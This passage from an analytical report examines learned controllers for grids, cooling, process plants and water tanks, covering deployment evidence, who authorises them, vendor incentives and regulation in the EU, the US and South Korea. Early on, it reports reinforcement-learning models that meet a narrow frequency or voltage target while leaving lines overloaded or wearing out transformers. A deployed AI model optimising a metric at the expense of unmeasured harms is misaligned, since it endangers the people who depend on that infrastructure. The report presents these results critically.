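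On smaller networks, the team also trained models with line data that were wrong by up to 20% and tested them with accurate data. The models still kept voltages within limits, though the errors could increase power losses. The accurate grid was also a simulation, so Shi and colleagues claim too much when they conclude that such models are suitable for managing real grids. The test did not include late readings or transformers that fail to respond.

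In another of their experiments, a model could adjust 17 transformers on a 200-bus network. It corrected the voltages, but it moved at least 14 of the transformers in each of 10,000 test cases, and all 17 in 2,605 of them. No grid company would want this, because each movement wears the equipment. After the team added a strong reward for leaving transformers alone, the same model never moved more than 11.

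A target can also leave out a danger. *Coordinated Frequency Control through Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tested models with operational data from the East China Grid. Three of them corrected every frequency problem and would have scored perfectly on a measure of frequency alone, but lines were still overloaded afterwards in 68, 86 and 16 cases.

A prototype in China came closer to live use. *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation* describes software in the control centre of Jiangsu Electric Power Company that exchanged data with the energy management system every five minutes. It took less than 20 milliseconds to choose actions that would regulate voltages and reduce losses. The developers support these claims with numerical studies on snapshots of the actual grid. This is good evidence that the software could run in a control centre,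 but it doesn't show that its commands ever operated equipment.

*RL2Grid* (2025), a set of test problems designed with grid operators, finds that existing reinforcement-learning methods struggle with the long-term goals and hard physical limits of real grids. Most of the individual studies are more optimistic. Cassiadoro and colleagues had attributed the slow adoption of AI to grid records that contain few of the rare events that matter most, constant changes in the grid's layout, and rules that restrict cloud-based software in the power industry. Those rules could be an obstacle for a cloud-based controller like Google's even if it worked perfectly.

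Most of the real-world uses that Cassiadoro and colleagues listed were forecasting and equipment monitoring. One exception was Siemens' Active Network Management, software that automatically adjusts a grid when a new solar park or consumer connects. They do not make clear whether a learned model or conventional software chooses the adjustments, so this example is weak evidence that learned models control working grids.

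Grids probably lag behind cooling more because of who a mistake affects and how hard it is to try a model on a small part of the system than because of speed. The Jiangsu prototype worked at the same five-minute interval as Google's system. Google could start with some of its own data centres, but bad voltage commands on a transmission grid can affect customers of several companies at once, and no one can fully separate half of a connected grid to use as a comparison. A grid company could still start with a few transformers at one substation, within limits that keep neighbouring voltages acceptable whatever the model commands.

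### What the approved cases share

| | Google data centres | Two commercial buildings | Japanese distillation column | Fadhili gas plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the model controls | Cooling equipment, every five minutes | 12 set points and equipment choices, every five minutes | Valve openings | Acid gas removal, exact commands unpublished |
| Outside protection | Local constraint check | Building-management system's checks | Existing interlocks and shutdown equipment | Existing safety functions |
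| Who let it take control | Google, with an exit for operators | Operator of the building-management system | The plant's owner, with Yokogawa | Not stated |
| Evidence before live control | Use in advisory mode | Historical data, tests of predicted effects | Simulator, past data, live data | Simulator, then three phases |
| Fallback | Conventional rules | Conventional controller | Manual control, presumably | Not stated |
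| Savings measured against | Past performance | Conventional control on alternate days | Earlier manual control | Not stated |

All four processes change slowly compared with a power grid. Chilled water warms up over minutes, and the level in most columns changes over minutes too, which usually leaves time for a person or a conventional controller to step in. Each model also controls only one part of a site, and its developers left the existing protection in place. A mediocre command in these plants mostly wastes energy or spoils some product, and the protection outside the model guards against the rare command that could do more harm.

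A working fallback is well documented only in the two commercial buildings, where the conventional controller ran every other day. That schedule was meant to measure savings, but it also tested the handover dozens of times and kept the old controller in working order. The water company would get the same benefit if it kept alternating between the hill tank's model and the fixed control law after its trial.

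A company considering a supplier's model should ask for the numbers missing from the announcements. The most useful are how often operators rejected the model's recommendations in advisory mode, how often a limiter or interlock stopped it, and how often someone switched it off and why. A supplier with a year of live operation should have all three in its logs.

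## Who authorises the change within the operating company

At the two commercial buildings, people must have judged the model good enough to try and accepted that it might make mistakes. Someone then had to switch it on, and others could switch it off. When a company says that a manager "authorised" a model, it could mean any of these four decisions, and one person is rarely the right choice to make all four.

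### Four separate decisions

Approving the design means judging whether the model, its limits, its fallback controller and the evidence for them are adequate. This is a technical judgement, so only people who can read the test reports should make it.

Engineers may calculate that the chemical tank will overflow once in 10,000 years, but someone still has to decide whether to accept that remaining risk. That person should be able to pay for a second gauge if the risk is too high. NASA's *NPR 8000.4C* requires clear and transparent processes for accepting risk, and *NPD 8700.1F* calls for the consent of an official who represents those exposed to the harm, unless compliance with a standard or policy already establishes consent. The people who live below the hill tank have no such official inside the water company, which is one argument for giving a public regulator a say.

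The decision to enable the model on a given shift depends on whether the plant is within the operating envelope at the time. The people who approved the model months earlier could not have known, for example, that a technician would remove a gauge for calibration.

Stopping the model should need the least justification. Anyone on shift should be able to stop it without asking if an unnecessary stop wastes a little electricity but a late one floods a street. Restarting the model is then a new decision to enable it. Letting anyone stop the model is harder in cases like the Japanese distillation column, where the fallback is probably an operator working the valves by hand, so the company must make sure someone on every shift can do that.

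Published guidance is clearer about who should take part than about who should decide. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from nine agencies, lists senior leaders, technical experts, cyber security teams and any vendors the company needs as key stakeholders, but does not assign the final decision to any of them. The ISA Global Cybersecurity Alliance, an industry group, similarly recommends that companies define AI-related roles.

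### The candidates

| Candidate | Knowledge | Accountability | Independence from the savings | Power to refuse | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control-room operator | Tonight's plant, but not the model's tests | Often first in line for blame | Fairly high | Strong on shift, if managers support it | Enabling and stopping |
| Process-safety engineer | Hazards and protection, less often machine learning | For the safety analysis | High, unless the project pays the engineer | Depends on who the engineer reports to | Approving the design |
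| Plant manager | The whole plant, in less detail | For cost, output and safety together | Low | Strong | Accepting small risks |
| Board | Little detail about the plant | For the whole company | Low to moderate | Final | Setting the tolerable risk |
| Independent assessor | Test methods and other plants | For the assessment only | High, if the fee doesn't depend on the answer | None, unless the company grants a veto | Checking designs where failure could be severe |
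| Vendor | The model | As far as the contract goes | None, if savings determine its fee | Can withhold or stop the model | Supplying evidence and stopping |

The case for letting control-room operators authorise the change is that they see the model's successes and mistakes every day. Ford (2026), in *Industrial AI Is Ready for More Authority*, reports that a Honeywell assistant at a TotalEnergies refinery predicted possible alarm incidents up to ten minutes ahead. Operators can check such predictions against what happens next. Ford, who works for Honeywell, argues that operators will decide how much authority AI gets. However, the article seems to use "operators" for both companies and people on shift. The difference matters because someone on shift who has watched a month of good predictions has sound reason to trust the model on a similar night, but little basis for judging what it would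 do if a main burst.

A process-safety engineer is better able to make that judgement, because it depends on hazards, test cases and independent protection layers. But engineers may get the blame for an accident and no credit for the savings, so they have a reason to keep asking for one more test. A company can reduce this problem by requiring any engineer who refuses approval to state what evidence would change the decision.

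The plant manager most directly weighs the model's risks against the drawbacks of doing without it, including tired operators and wasted power. The manager is therefore a natural choice, but one with an energy-saving target has a personal reason to find the evidence sufficient. A board can compare the model's risk with the company's other risks and find money to reduce it, but will usually know the model only from a summary. *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* (2025), a briefing by control-system suppliers and other specialists whom ISA brought together, raises a similar problem below board level. It notes that utilities rely on traditional risk committees to manage AI, and that few people understand generative AI deeply.

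An outside assessor brings experience from other plants and has no savings target to meet. However, ISA's *Industrial AI and Its Impact on Automation* describes AI as having "no well-established assurance regime". Two competent assessors could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model, and a company could hire the more lenient one. The model may also drift after the assessor has delivered the report and left.

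The vendor knows the model best and may be the first to learn of a fault, because it can see the same software running at other sites. But it also wants to sell its product. The ISA briefing comes from suppliers who say they want to deploy AI for their customers, yet it proposes a "bright line" that would restrict their own products. Under this rule, generative AI in the most critical systems could act only through a human "command broker" who decides on each action. Other machine learning could act autonomously even in those systems, because the briefing regards it as deterministic and therefore testable.

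That second part is too generous because nobody can test every combination of readings, even though a trained network may always give the same answer to the same readings. The briefing also points out that sector regulations typically bind infrastructure owners, not suppliers. An owner that lets the supplier decide may therefore remain responsible for the result.

### Keeping the proposer and the approver apart

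A company can't expect an impartial decision from someone whose project depends on approval. According to NASA's *Technical Authority Process*, the agency keeps the people who run its programmes organisationally and financially separate from those with institutional authority, which includes engineering and safety. The financial separation is easy to overlook, but a safety engineer paid by the pump project could lose their job for refusing approval.

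Borouge, a petrochemical company in the United Arab Emirates, shows how strong the financial pressure can be. Ford reports that in a recent pilot at Borouge's Ruwais plant, an AI agent found and corrected abnormal situations with minimal operator oversight. Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Borouge advances AI operations at Ruwais facility* reports that the trials took place in live production and indicated that operating costs could fall by up to 15%. Energy Connects' *Borouge completes AI proof of concept in Ruwais* describes the project as a core part of a programme that aimed to generate $575 million in value in 2025. Anyone responsible for meeting part of that target would be a poor choice as sole judge of whether the evidence was good enough, though none of this suggests that Borouge made an unsafe decision.

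The conflict remains when a company develops the model itself. Melbourne Water's own staff built a program that learns which pumps to run at a treatment plant, and the Australian Water Association's *How a major water provider used AI to cut pump-station energy costs* reports an expected saving of around 20% a year in the pump station's energy costs. No vendor takes a share of that saving, but a team that has spent months on a program usually wants to see it used, so someone outside the team should approve it.

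The company should also choose the approver early. In *CISA's AI Guidance to Power Plants*, written for the power-plant operator NAES, Wills advises plants to set up AI governance before they buy anything. The approver can easily refuse a proposal at that stage, but after a six-month pilot and a press release, colleagues may see a refusal as an attempt to sabotage the project.

### A vendor that takes a share of the savings

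Water systems already use energy savings performance contracts, which pay for equipment out of the money it saves on energy. The UNC Environmental Finance Center describes these contracts as a growing way to fund, design and build such projects. Learned models are also starting to be used to save energy. In Trier, Germany, neural networks forecast water demand for the next 24 hours, and a system from the vendor Xylem uses the forecasts to adjust pumping and tank filling. Xylem's *Climate-neutral drinking-water supply* reports savings of up to €100,000 a year for the whole programme, which also uses local renewable power.

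Suppose a different vendor offers the hill tank's owner closed-loop pump control. The vendor expects to save the owner €100,000 a year and wants 40% of that. After six months it asks to lower the minimum level from 3.5 metres to 3.0, which would save another €10,000 a year by shifting more pumping to hours when electricity is cheaper. The tank would then hold less water when a main bursts. Suppose also that the yearly chance of running dry rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, and that running dry would cost €2 million in total.

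Let s be the vendor's share of the savings and k its share of the losses. If ΔS is the extra saving, Δp the extra yearly probability of running dry and L the loss, the vendor gains from the change when

s × ΔS > k × Δp × L

The extra expected loss is 0.009 × €2 million, or €18,000 a year, so the change is expected to lose money overall. But if the vendor bears none of the loss, it gains €4,000 a year. If it bore 40% of the loss, its expected share would be €7,200, which is more than it gains, so it would have no reason to ask for the change. In theory, setting k equal to s aligns the vendor's interest with the total. A common kind of liability cap would undo this, because with liability capped at one year's fee of €40,000, the vendor's expected extra payment is only €360.

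The water company can have the same incentive. It keeps €6,000 of the extra saving, and if its customers bear 80% of the total loss and the vendor none, the company's own expected loss is only €3,600. The company and the vendor would both gain from the change while the town lost, so even with a good contract, the change needs an approver who considers the town's losses too.

How the request fares depends on who holds the authority:

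| Design | What happens to the request | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One accountable executive | The executive weighs the saving against the risk | Quick, and everyone knows who decided | One person to persuade or put under pressure |
| Two keys, operations and safety | Both must agree | A savings target can't carry the decision alone | Slower, and good proposals fail more often |
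| Independent assessor with a veto | An outsider examines the evidence | Most distance from the savings | Cost, and no settled standard to apply |
| Vendor-run service | The vendor changes its own limit | Needs the least expertise from the company | The vendor keeps part of the saving and may bear little of the loss |

The executive is a stronger choice than a committee in one respect, because a single person who has to answer for the whole arrangement has a reason to ask whether anything has gone unchecked. ISA observes that AI systems often come from complex, decentralised projects in which different groups collect the data, train the model and install it. Each group may assume that another has checked how the tank copes with a burst main.

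Requiring two people to approve a change works better if they check different things. If each would catch 70% of bad proposals and their misses are independent, only 9% get past both. If both rely on the vendor's summary and miss the same proposals, 30% do. Skitka and colleagues found that two-person crews made as many automation errors as individuals, which is a reason to give the two approvers different questions. The operations approver could check whether the staff can run the plant this way, and the safety approver whether the tank still holds enough water for a burst main. Requiring both approvals also means losing some savings. If each approver wrongly refuses 10% of good proposals, independently, the company loses 19% of them.

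An assessor's fee of €15,000 would equal two and a half years of the company's share of the extra saving. The company could easily justify that at a plant where an overflow could kill someone, but would struggle to justify it for half a metre of water.

Vendor-run control makes the most sense for a small utility that employs nobody who understands the model. The vendor can watch the model around the clock and apply what it has learned at other sites. The utility can keep most of this benefit if the vendor runs the model while the utility alone controls the limiter and the switch that enables the model. CISA's advice to buyers supports this split. It says that contracts should give the operator control over disabling AI features, and that buyers should ask whether the product can work without a continuous connection to the vendor. It also says that vendors should disclose any sign that their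 AI can take inappropriate action.

For the hill tank, the best arrangement is probably to have two people approve the design and any change to its limits, and then have an executive accept the remaining risk within a level the board has set. The operator then enables the model on each shift. The operator and the vendor can each stop it, but the vendor can't turn it back on.

### The moral crumple zone

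*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that when an automated system fails, the person nearest to it can take the blame despite having had little control over the failure. This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off pumps that would have helped cool the reactor. Managers had ignored repeated trouble with the filters that started the accident. Early headlines blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but objects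 to treating their actions separately from the control room's design and the managers' decisions.

Certification can produce the same result. Elish writes that an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails, only the pilot is considered at fault. A contract for a pump-control model could have the same effect if it counts the model as successful whenever it warns the operator 60 seconds before handing over control, whether or not 60 seconds is enough.

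When the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, by contrast, the manufacturer took the blame, not the technicians, who could not have known that the machine had malfunctioned. News of the accidents also came out only after months of investigation. The comparison suggests that an operator with partial information and a cancel button may be more likely to be blamed than one with neither. Elish draws on a few well-known accidents and studies public blame, not legal liability, so her work shows how operators can come to be blamed but not how often they are.

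In a fictional incident in the ISA briefing, an operator named Jim follows an AI assistant's advice on how much power a vehicle-charging station may draw, and the line supplying the station disconnects. The investigation lists Jim's decision among the causes. It also concludes that software checks and a link to live grid data could have prevented the incident, but an operator on shift can't install either.

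A company can guard against this by having people sign only for what they can examine and change. The operator would sign that the gauges agree and that nobody is working on the pump. The safety engineer would sign that the tests support the limits, and the executive would sign for the remaining risk. Records also have to show who or what issued each command. CISA advises logging an AI system under an identity separate from any user's, so that investigators can tell the model's commands from a person's.

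Keeping operators' and engineers' names off the approval, as one response to Elish, would spare them some blame but take away their strongest means of refusing. If a project needs the engineer's signature, it can't proceed until the engineer is satisfied. Otherwise, the engineer has to object, find a sympathetic manager and win an argument against people with a savings target. Some organisations support refusal with a formal procedure. NASA's governance directive (2023) includes a Formal Dissent process, and *Scaling AI Responsibly Across Industrial Operations*, from the IT auditors' association ISACA, calls for an override that operators are "trained and authorized to use".

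If the person who signs would suffer for refusing, the signature is likely to provide someone to blame without protecting the plant. A company can check for this by asking what happened to the last person who refused and by reading its vendor contract. In the hill-tank example, the vendor loses about €110 in fees each day the model is off. The company could agree to pay that amount for up to 20 stopped days a year, at most about €2,200, so that the vendor has much less reason to press the operator to turn the model back on.

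## What laws, regulators and official guidance require

In the arrangement suggested for the hill tank, everyone who approves the model works for the water company. The people who live below the tank have a say only through a public authority, and only if the law gives that authority one. Laws differ in what triggers a duty, which may be the model's purpose, the harm it could do or a change to the plant. Except in nuclear power and for some machinery, they usually do not require anyone outside the company to approve the model before it takes control.

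### The EU AI Act

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. One high-risk category covers AI intended as a safety component in running road traffic, critical digital infrastructure such as cloud computing centres, or supplies of electricity, gas, heat and water. The duties for this category were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards were late. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the duties that standard covers. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

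The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops the system or puts its name on it, and the deployer, which uses it. A water company that trains its own model for its own pumps is both. The provider must manage risks throughout the system's life, document how it works, ensure that it keeps logs, and design it so that people can oversee it. Those people must be able to understand its limits, override it and stop it. The Act doesn't require them to approve each action, but it does call for them to remain aware of automation bias. Experiments on this bias suggest that awareness alone prevents few errors.

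The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An operator who can't refuse a recommendation without calling the shift manager arguably lacks that authority. The oversight duty doesn't specify how much time operators must have, so a company could comply with its wording by assigning a trained operator who has 90 seconds for each decision.

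Under the Act, no outside body has to approve an infrastructure system beforehand. The provider follows the "internal control" procedure in Article 43, quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43*, without a notified body (an independent assessor designated by a government). The provider must check its own work, declare that the system complies, register it and keep a file that an authority can inspect later.

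Systems already in use before December 2027 are exempt from these duties unless their design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption applies to a type and model of system, so a vendor that has lawfully sold one pump controller before the deadline can keep selling identical ones afterwards. This spares companies from replacing working equipment, but it also gives them a reason to install a model just before the deadline and leave its faults unfixed.

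Retraining makes the exemption hard to apply. The Act treats a significant change as a "substantial modification", roughly one that affects the system's compliance or purpose and that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment. A model installed before the deadline may have had no such assessment, so it's unclear whether retraining it every month counts as a substantial modification. A company that relies on the exemption should record what each retraining changed and why it thinks the design stayed the same.

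### What counts as a safety component

The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May 2026, and they were still a draft in early October. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026) reports that the consultation ran until 23 July and that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of the year. Even the final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. National authorities will probably still use the guidelines as a starting point, so a company that departs from them needs a good written reason.

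McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's summary, sets out three conditions that an infrastructure system must meet to be high-risk. It must be intended for use as a safety component, it must serve one of the listed kinds of infrastructure, and a government must have designated the company using it as a "critical entity" under a separate EU directive. To count as a safety component, the system has to protect the infrastructure's physical integrity directly, for example by detecting a situation that may lead directly to harm or by supervising another system that performs a safety function. Software intended only to optimise performance, efficiency or cost doesn't qualify.

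This test differs from asking whether a model moves equipment. The table shows the result for the tank and for the Commission's two traffic examples, assuming the company is a designated critical entity.

| Learned model | Changes equipment without a person acting on each output? | High-risk under the draft? |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses the tank's set point to save electricity | Yes | Probably not |
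| Forecasts demand for an automatic pump schedule | Yes | Probably not |
| Serves as a pressure sensor in water-pressure monitoring | Only if a program acts on its readings | Yes |
| Stops the pump at 4.8 metres | Yes | Very probably |
| Monitors traffic and adjusts the lights | Yes | Yes |
| Analyses traffic but triggers no changes | No | No |

EU governments were distinguishing management systems from safety components before the guidelines existed. According to Jama Software's *The AI Act's fine line on critical infrastructure*, they used a dam as an example while negotiating the Act. The mechanism that opens the dam is part of the management system, and the technology that monitors the water pressure is the safety component. A learned model that only monitors the pressure would therefore be high-risk, while one that opens the gates might not be.

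Drawing the line here is defensible. If a separate device reliably prevents the overflow, the set-point model's mistakes mostly waste electricity, and the law should focus on the device. Thousands of companies run pump schedulers and demand forecasters, and applying every high-risk duty to each of these systems would take engineers away from more dangerous equipment. Technical safety standards relax their requirements for similar reasons when AI can't affect a safety function.

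But the draft test doesn't require the company to show that the separate protection exists and works. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of examples, excludes a demand forecaster for electricity grids because "the core safety functions are handled separately". Buncefield and Taum Sauk also had separate protective devices, and those devices failed. An optimiser's mistakes can also make the trip act more often, and no trip protects the town if the model lets the tank run low just before a heatwave.

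In another of the Commission's examples, a model forecasts grid imbalances, perhaps every 15 minutes, under a worker's supervision. The Commission accepts that a malfunction could affect grid stability and disrupt the electricity supply, but it doesn't classify the model as high-risk because the link to harm isn't direct. That test is difficult to apply to a grid, where most harm passes through several pieces of equipment before it reaches a customer.

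### Where the draft is inconsistent

The Commission excludes the traffic-analysis system partly because traffic systems can function without it. Yet it includes a model that recognises heavy vehicles on weak bridges, partly because bridge managers don't need it. The bridge example follows the Act more closely. Recital 55 (ai-act-law.eu, *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*) describes safety components as protecting infrastructure directly while "not necessary in order for the system to function". A company therefore can't safely argue that its model is low-risk just because the plant would run without it.

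The role of the operator is also unclear. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* (2026) explains that, under the draft's general principles, keeping a person involved does not affect whether a system is high-risk. That is sensible, since otherwise a company could escape the duties by adding an "accept" button. But the Commission excludes a model that warns of impending power cuts from the high-risk category, partly because it doesn't act by itself and only gives the control room more options. Yet it includes a model that detects anomalies to support decisions about load distribution, grid stability or shutdowns, even though the two models could run the same software on the same data.

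The Act's definition of a safety component creates a bigger difficulty. Since July 2026, a component has met the definition if it fulfils a safety function, or if its failure or malfunction would endanger people or property. An optimiser could meet the second condition. The European Union explains in the amending regulation that systems solely for performance optimisation or automation have no safety function, but this explanation concerns the first condition.

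For products, the draft guidelines do consider the consequences of failure. According to Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), they treat a model that improves combustion in a household gas appliance as a safety component because its failure could produce carbon monoxide or cause a fire or an explosion. This applies even if the supplier describes the model's purpose as efficiency. A model that improves combustion in a town's heating plant might fall outside the infrastructure category, where purpose counts for more. It's hard to see why a household boiler should get closer scrutiny than the town's plant. A company whose optimiser could hurt someone should therefore not treat the draft as a permanent exemption.

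High-risk duties also depend on whether a government has designated the company as critical. Two neighbouring water companies could run the same learned trip on identical tanks, and only the designated one would have these duties. Governments had until July 2026 to identify their critical entities, but most had yet to implement the directive in September 2025, according to Agence Europe's *Critical infrastructures; Commission publishes guidelines to help Member States implement 2022 directive*. If some are still late, their countries could have almost no designated companies. A vendor may not know which customers are designated, because companies needn't reveal it. A designated company can demand high-risk compliance in its purchasing documents without disclosing its status, since undesignated companies can make the same demand.

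### Self-evolving machinery

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, is stricter but covers a narrower group of products. A notified body must assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" before they go on sale, so the manufacturer can't choose internal control. A learned device sold to stop a dangerous pump would need this outside assessment if it fell within that description.

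A device that keeps learning in service is clearly "self-evolving", but it is less clear whether the term covers a network that its maker trained once and then froze. The maker could argue that the network no longer evolves because its behaviour is now fixed, while an inspector could answer that machine learning still determined that behaviour. The frozen network is easier for a safety engineer to test, but it still lacks a written rule to check, so a cautious maker would ask a notified body before assuming that it is exempt.

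The July 2026 amendments moved machinery out of the part of the AI Act that applies directly to products. The Commission must instead add matching AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. This should spare manufacturers two overlapping sets of rules, but between January 2027 and August 2028 they will know the route to approval before they know all the AI requirements.

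### Joint guidance from cyber security agencies

The December 2025 guidance from CISA, Australia's cyber security agency and seven partner agencies covers much that the EU's draft test leaves out. It concerns any AI in operational technology, whatever the AI is for, including an optimiser that writes set points.

The agencies advise companies to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, test systems outside the production environment first, and set thresholds for returning to conventional control. Their firmest advice is that companies should almost certainly not use language models to make safety decisions. For the hill tank, a company could follow this advice by running a hardware-in-the-loop test, then a supervised trial, and having the fixed control law take over if the level leaves the 3.4 to 4.6 metre range or the model misses two updates.

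The guidance is not binding. No agency approves a model under it, and none can fine a company for ignoring it. The word "limit" could also mean either a ban on closed-loop control or a modest cap on its range. The guidance still has some practical force, because after an accident a court or an insurer could reasonably ask why a company had disregarded the published advice of nine agencies.

### California's two bills and Montana's law

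California's SB 833 would have required a person to review and approve an AI system's proposed action in critical infrastructure before the system carried it out. The Senate passed it 37 to 0, but the Assembly held it, so it did not become law. A second bill, SB 1011, would have had the state's utility commission set standards. Senators moved it to the inactive file in May 2026, and it did not advance.

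The case for SB 833 is that it set a rule anyone could understand and put the burden on companies that want to remove people from decisions. Legislators didn't have to wait for an accident or learn how a neural network works. An inspector could check compliance from a log, without judging whether a company's test data were adequate.

Opponents of a rule requiring human approval for each action can point out that it treats a slow change to a water tank and a sudden power swing alike. Without exceptions, it would rule out learned control of any equipment that must respond before a person can review the action. Even where there is time for approval, the rule might do little for safety, since an operator who receives 100 recommendations a shift can comply by approving them all without checking them.

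A utility commission could address these objections by requiring approval for breakers, limits for pumps and separate protection for both, and by revising the standards as evidence accumulates. But everyone would have to wait while the commission wrote the standards, and it would need staff who understand learned controllers. Utilities and vendors would also know more than the commission about their own systems and would take part in every proceeding. A simple statutory rule would be less precise, but it would be harder for them to weaken over time.

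Montana passed the Right to Compute Act in 2025. The Act mainly restricts the state's power to limit private use of computing, but it also requires anyone who deploys an AI system that wholly or partly controls critical infrastructure to develop a reasonable risk-management policy. The policy must take account of a recognised framework, such as the one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

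Montana's law therefore applies based on control, which is closer to the engineering question than the EU's test of purpose. The duty is light because nobody outside the company approves the policy, and the law requires it only after deployment. If the water company switched its model on in March and wrote the policy in June, the town would have relied for three months on whatever precautions the company had taken.

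### Certified operators on the grid

US law regulates who operates the high-voltage grid more than which software they use. NERC's mandatory standards require the organisations that run the grid in real time to use NERC-certified system operators for that work. Operators must pass an examination to get the certificate and complete continuing training to keep it.

A learned model can't hold a certificate, so a company could not let software run the grid without a certified operator on duty. That alone doesn't mean the operator has to approve every command. Conventional software has adjusted the output of power stations every few seconds for decades, too often for an operator to approve each adjustment. A company could presumably let a learned model do a similar job under a certified operator's supervision. NERC's 2024 white paper goes further than the certification rule in saying that the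 operator should have the final input.

NERC also defines an "operating instruction" as a command from operating personnel to change or preserve the state of grid equipment, and it has rules about how people give and confirm such commands. Read literally, the definition excludes a command that a model sends directly to a breaker, because no person gave it. The company remains responsible for reliability, but the communication rules were written to prevent errors such as a misheard number and wouldn't catch an incorrect value generated by a model.

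These standards cover the bulk power system and mostly exclude local distribution. A state utility commission would usually regulate the faint-fault detector on a neighbourhood line. A utility could therefore need certified staff to supervise a learned controller on the transmission network but have no comparable duty for one on a local line that cuts power to 2,000 homes.

### Nuclear power

American nuclear rules come closest to a full system of prior approval. Under 10 CFR 50.54, a plant may let only licensed operators manipulate the reactor's controls, meaning the mechanisms that directly affect its reactivity or power level. Trainees and a few others may do so under a licensed operator's direction. Other equipment that could affect reactivity or power may be operated only with the knowledge and consent of a licensed operator at the controls.

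A learned model isn't a licensed operator, but that doesn't by itself rule out letting it move a nuclear reactor's control rods. Some reactors already have conventional systems that move rods automatically, which the NRC accepted as part of the plant's licensed design. A learned system would have to enter the design the same way, and the company would have to explain how the model's behaviour stays within the accidents that the safety analysis covers.

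A less obvious case is a model that adjusts the feedwater pumps, which supply the water that is turned into steam. Colder or faster feedwater can change the reactor's power, so the model would need the licensed operator's knowledge and consent. It isn't clear that enabling the model at the start of a shift counts as consent to a sharp change six hours later, so a careful company would define how large a change the consent covers.

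The second rule, 10 CFR 50.59, determines which changes a company may make to its plant without a licence amendment. The company assesses each proposed change against eight criteria and needs an amendment if the change meets any of them. It also needs one to change the plant's technical specifications, which are the operating limits attached to the licence. The criteria include more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident already analysed, more than a minimal increase in the likelihood that important safety equipment malfunctions, and the possibility of a type of accident not already analysed.

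For a model that predicts bearing failures on an isolated computer, the plant could probably answer no to all eight questions and proceed, as long as it kept its existing inspections. The feedwater model is a harder case because the safety analysis already includes a loss of feedwater, and the company has to show that the model wouldn't make that loss noticeably more frequent. Engineers can use failure records and a reviewed program to assess a conventional controller, but for a learned one they may have only three months of trials, which at best rule out failure rates above about one a month.

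A different criterion may cause more trouble. Under it, a company needs the NRC's approval for a change that could make important equipment malfunction with a result the safety analysis hasn't considered. Suppose the analysis covers the failure of either of two feedwater pumps, each with its own controller. A single model running both pumps could send them both the wrong speed at once. Unless the analysis already includes that event, the company needs approval, no matter how rarely the model errs. Giving each pump a separate limiter might solve the problem, so the rule can encourage a safer design.

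The company makes this assessment itself, so regulation still relies partly on self-authorisation. The company must keep written records and report to the NRC, at least every two years, any changes it made without approval. Inspectors can disagree with its reasoning afterwards. The NRC must approve in advance any change that breaks the assumptions of the safety analysis, whether that change is a learned model or a new valve.

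The NRC has not yet issued separate requirements for learned controllers, and its September 2026 workshop was for discussion only. An executive order of May 2025 required the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale within 18 months, so a company planning a project should check the current wording of both rules.

### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, addresses some cases that the EU leaves open. Its "high-impact" category includes AI that may significantly affect life, physical safety or basic rights and that serves a listed purpose, such as supplying energy, producing drinking water or running nuclear facilities. The AI doesn't have to protect the infrastructure directly, so a pump optimiser that could leave a town without water might qualify.

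Businesses that provide high-impact AI must have a risk-management plan, arrange for people to supervise the system, and keep records of what they did. They don't need approval beforehand. They must assess whether a system is high-impact themselves, but they can ask the science ministry to confirm their assessment. That option would be useful in the EU, where a vendor has to guess how an authority will interpret "direct". Here too, the rules may not cover a company that builds a model for its own use. The duties are aimed at businesses that develop AI or offer products and services with it, and it may be debatable whether a waterworks does either.

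### Prior approval, notification or self-authorisation

| Regime | What triggers the duty | Approval before use |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, draft test | AI that directly protects infrastructure at a designated critical entity | None from outside; the provider assesses itself |
| EU Machinery Regulation | A self-evolving safety component | Notified body |
| Joint agency guidance, not binding | Any AI in operational technology | None from outside |
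| SB 833, not enacted | An action proposed by AI in critical infrastructure | A person, for each action |
| Montana | AI that controls critical infrastructure | None; the policy may follow deployment |
| NERC standards | Running the high-voltage grid in real time | NERC certifies the operator, not the model |
| US nuclear rules | A change that meets any of eight criteria or alters operating limits | NRC |
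| South Korea | A listed use that could significantly affect people | None; the ministry can confirm the category |

Prior approval has the best chance of stopping a bad model before it hurts anyone. It also makes the company produce its evidence while the plant is still cheap to redesign. A public authority can also weigh losses that the company and vendor don't bear. When the vendor asked to lower the hill tank's minimum level, for example, a regulator acting for the town would have had more reason to refuse than the company or the vendor did.

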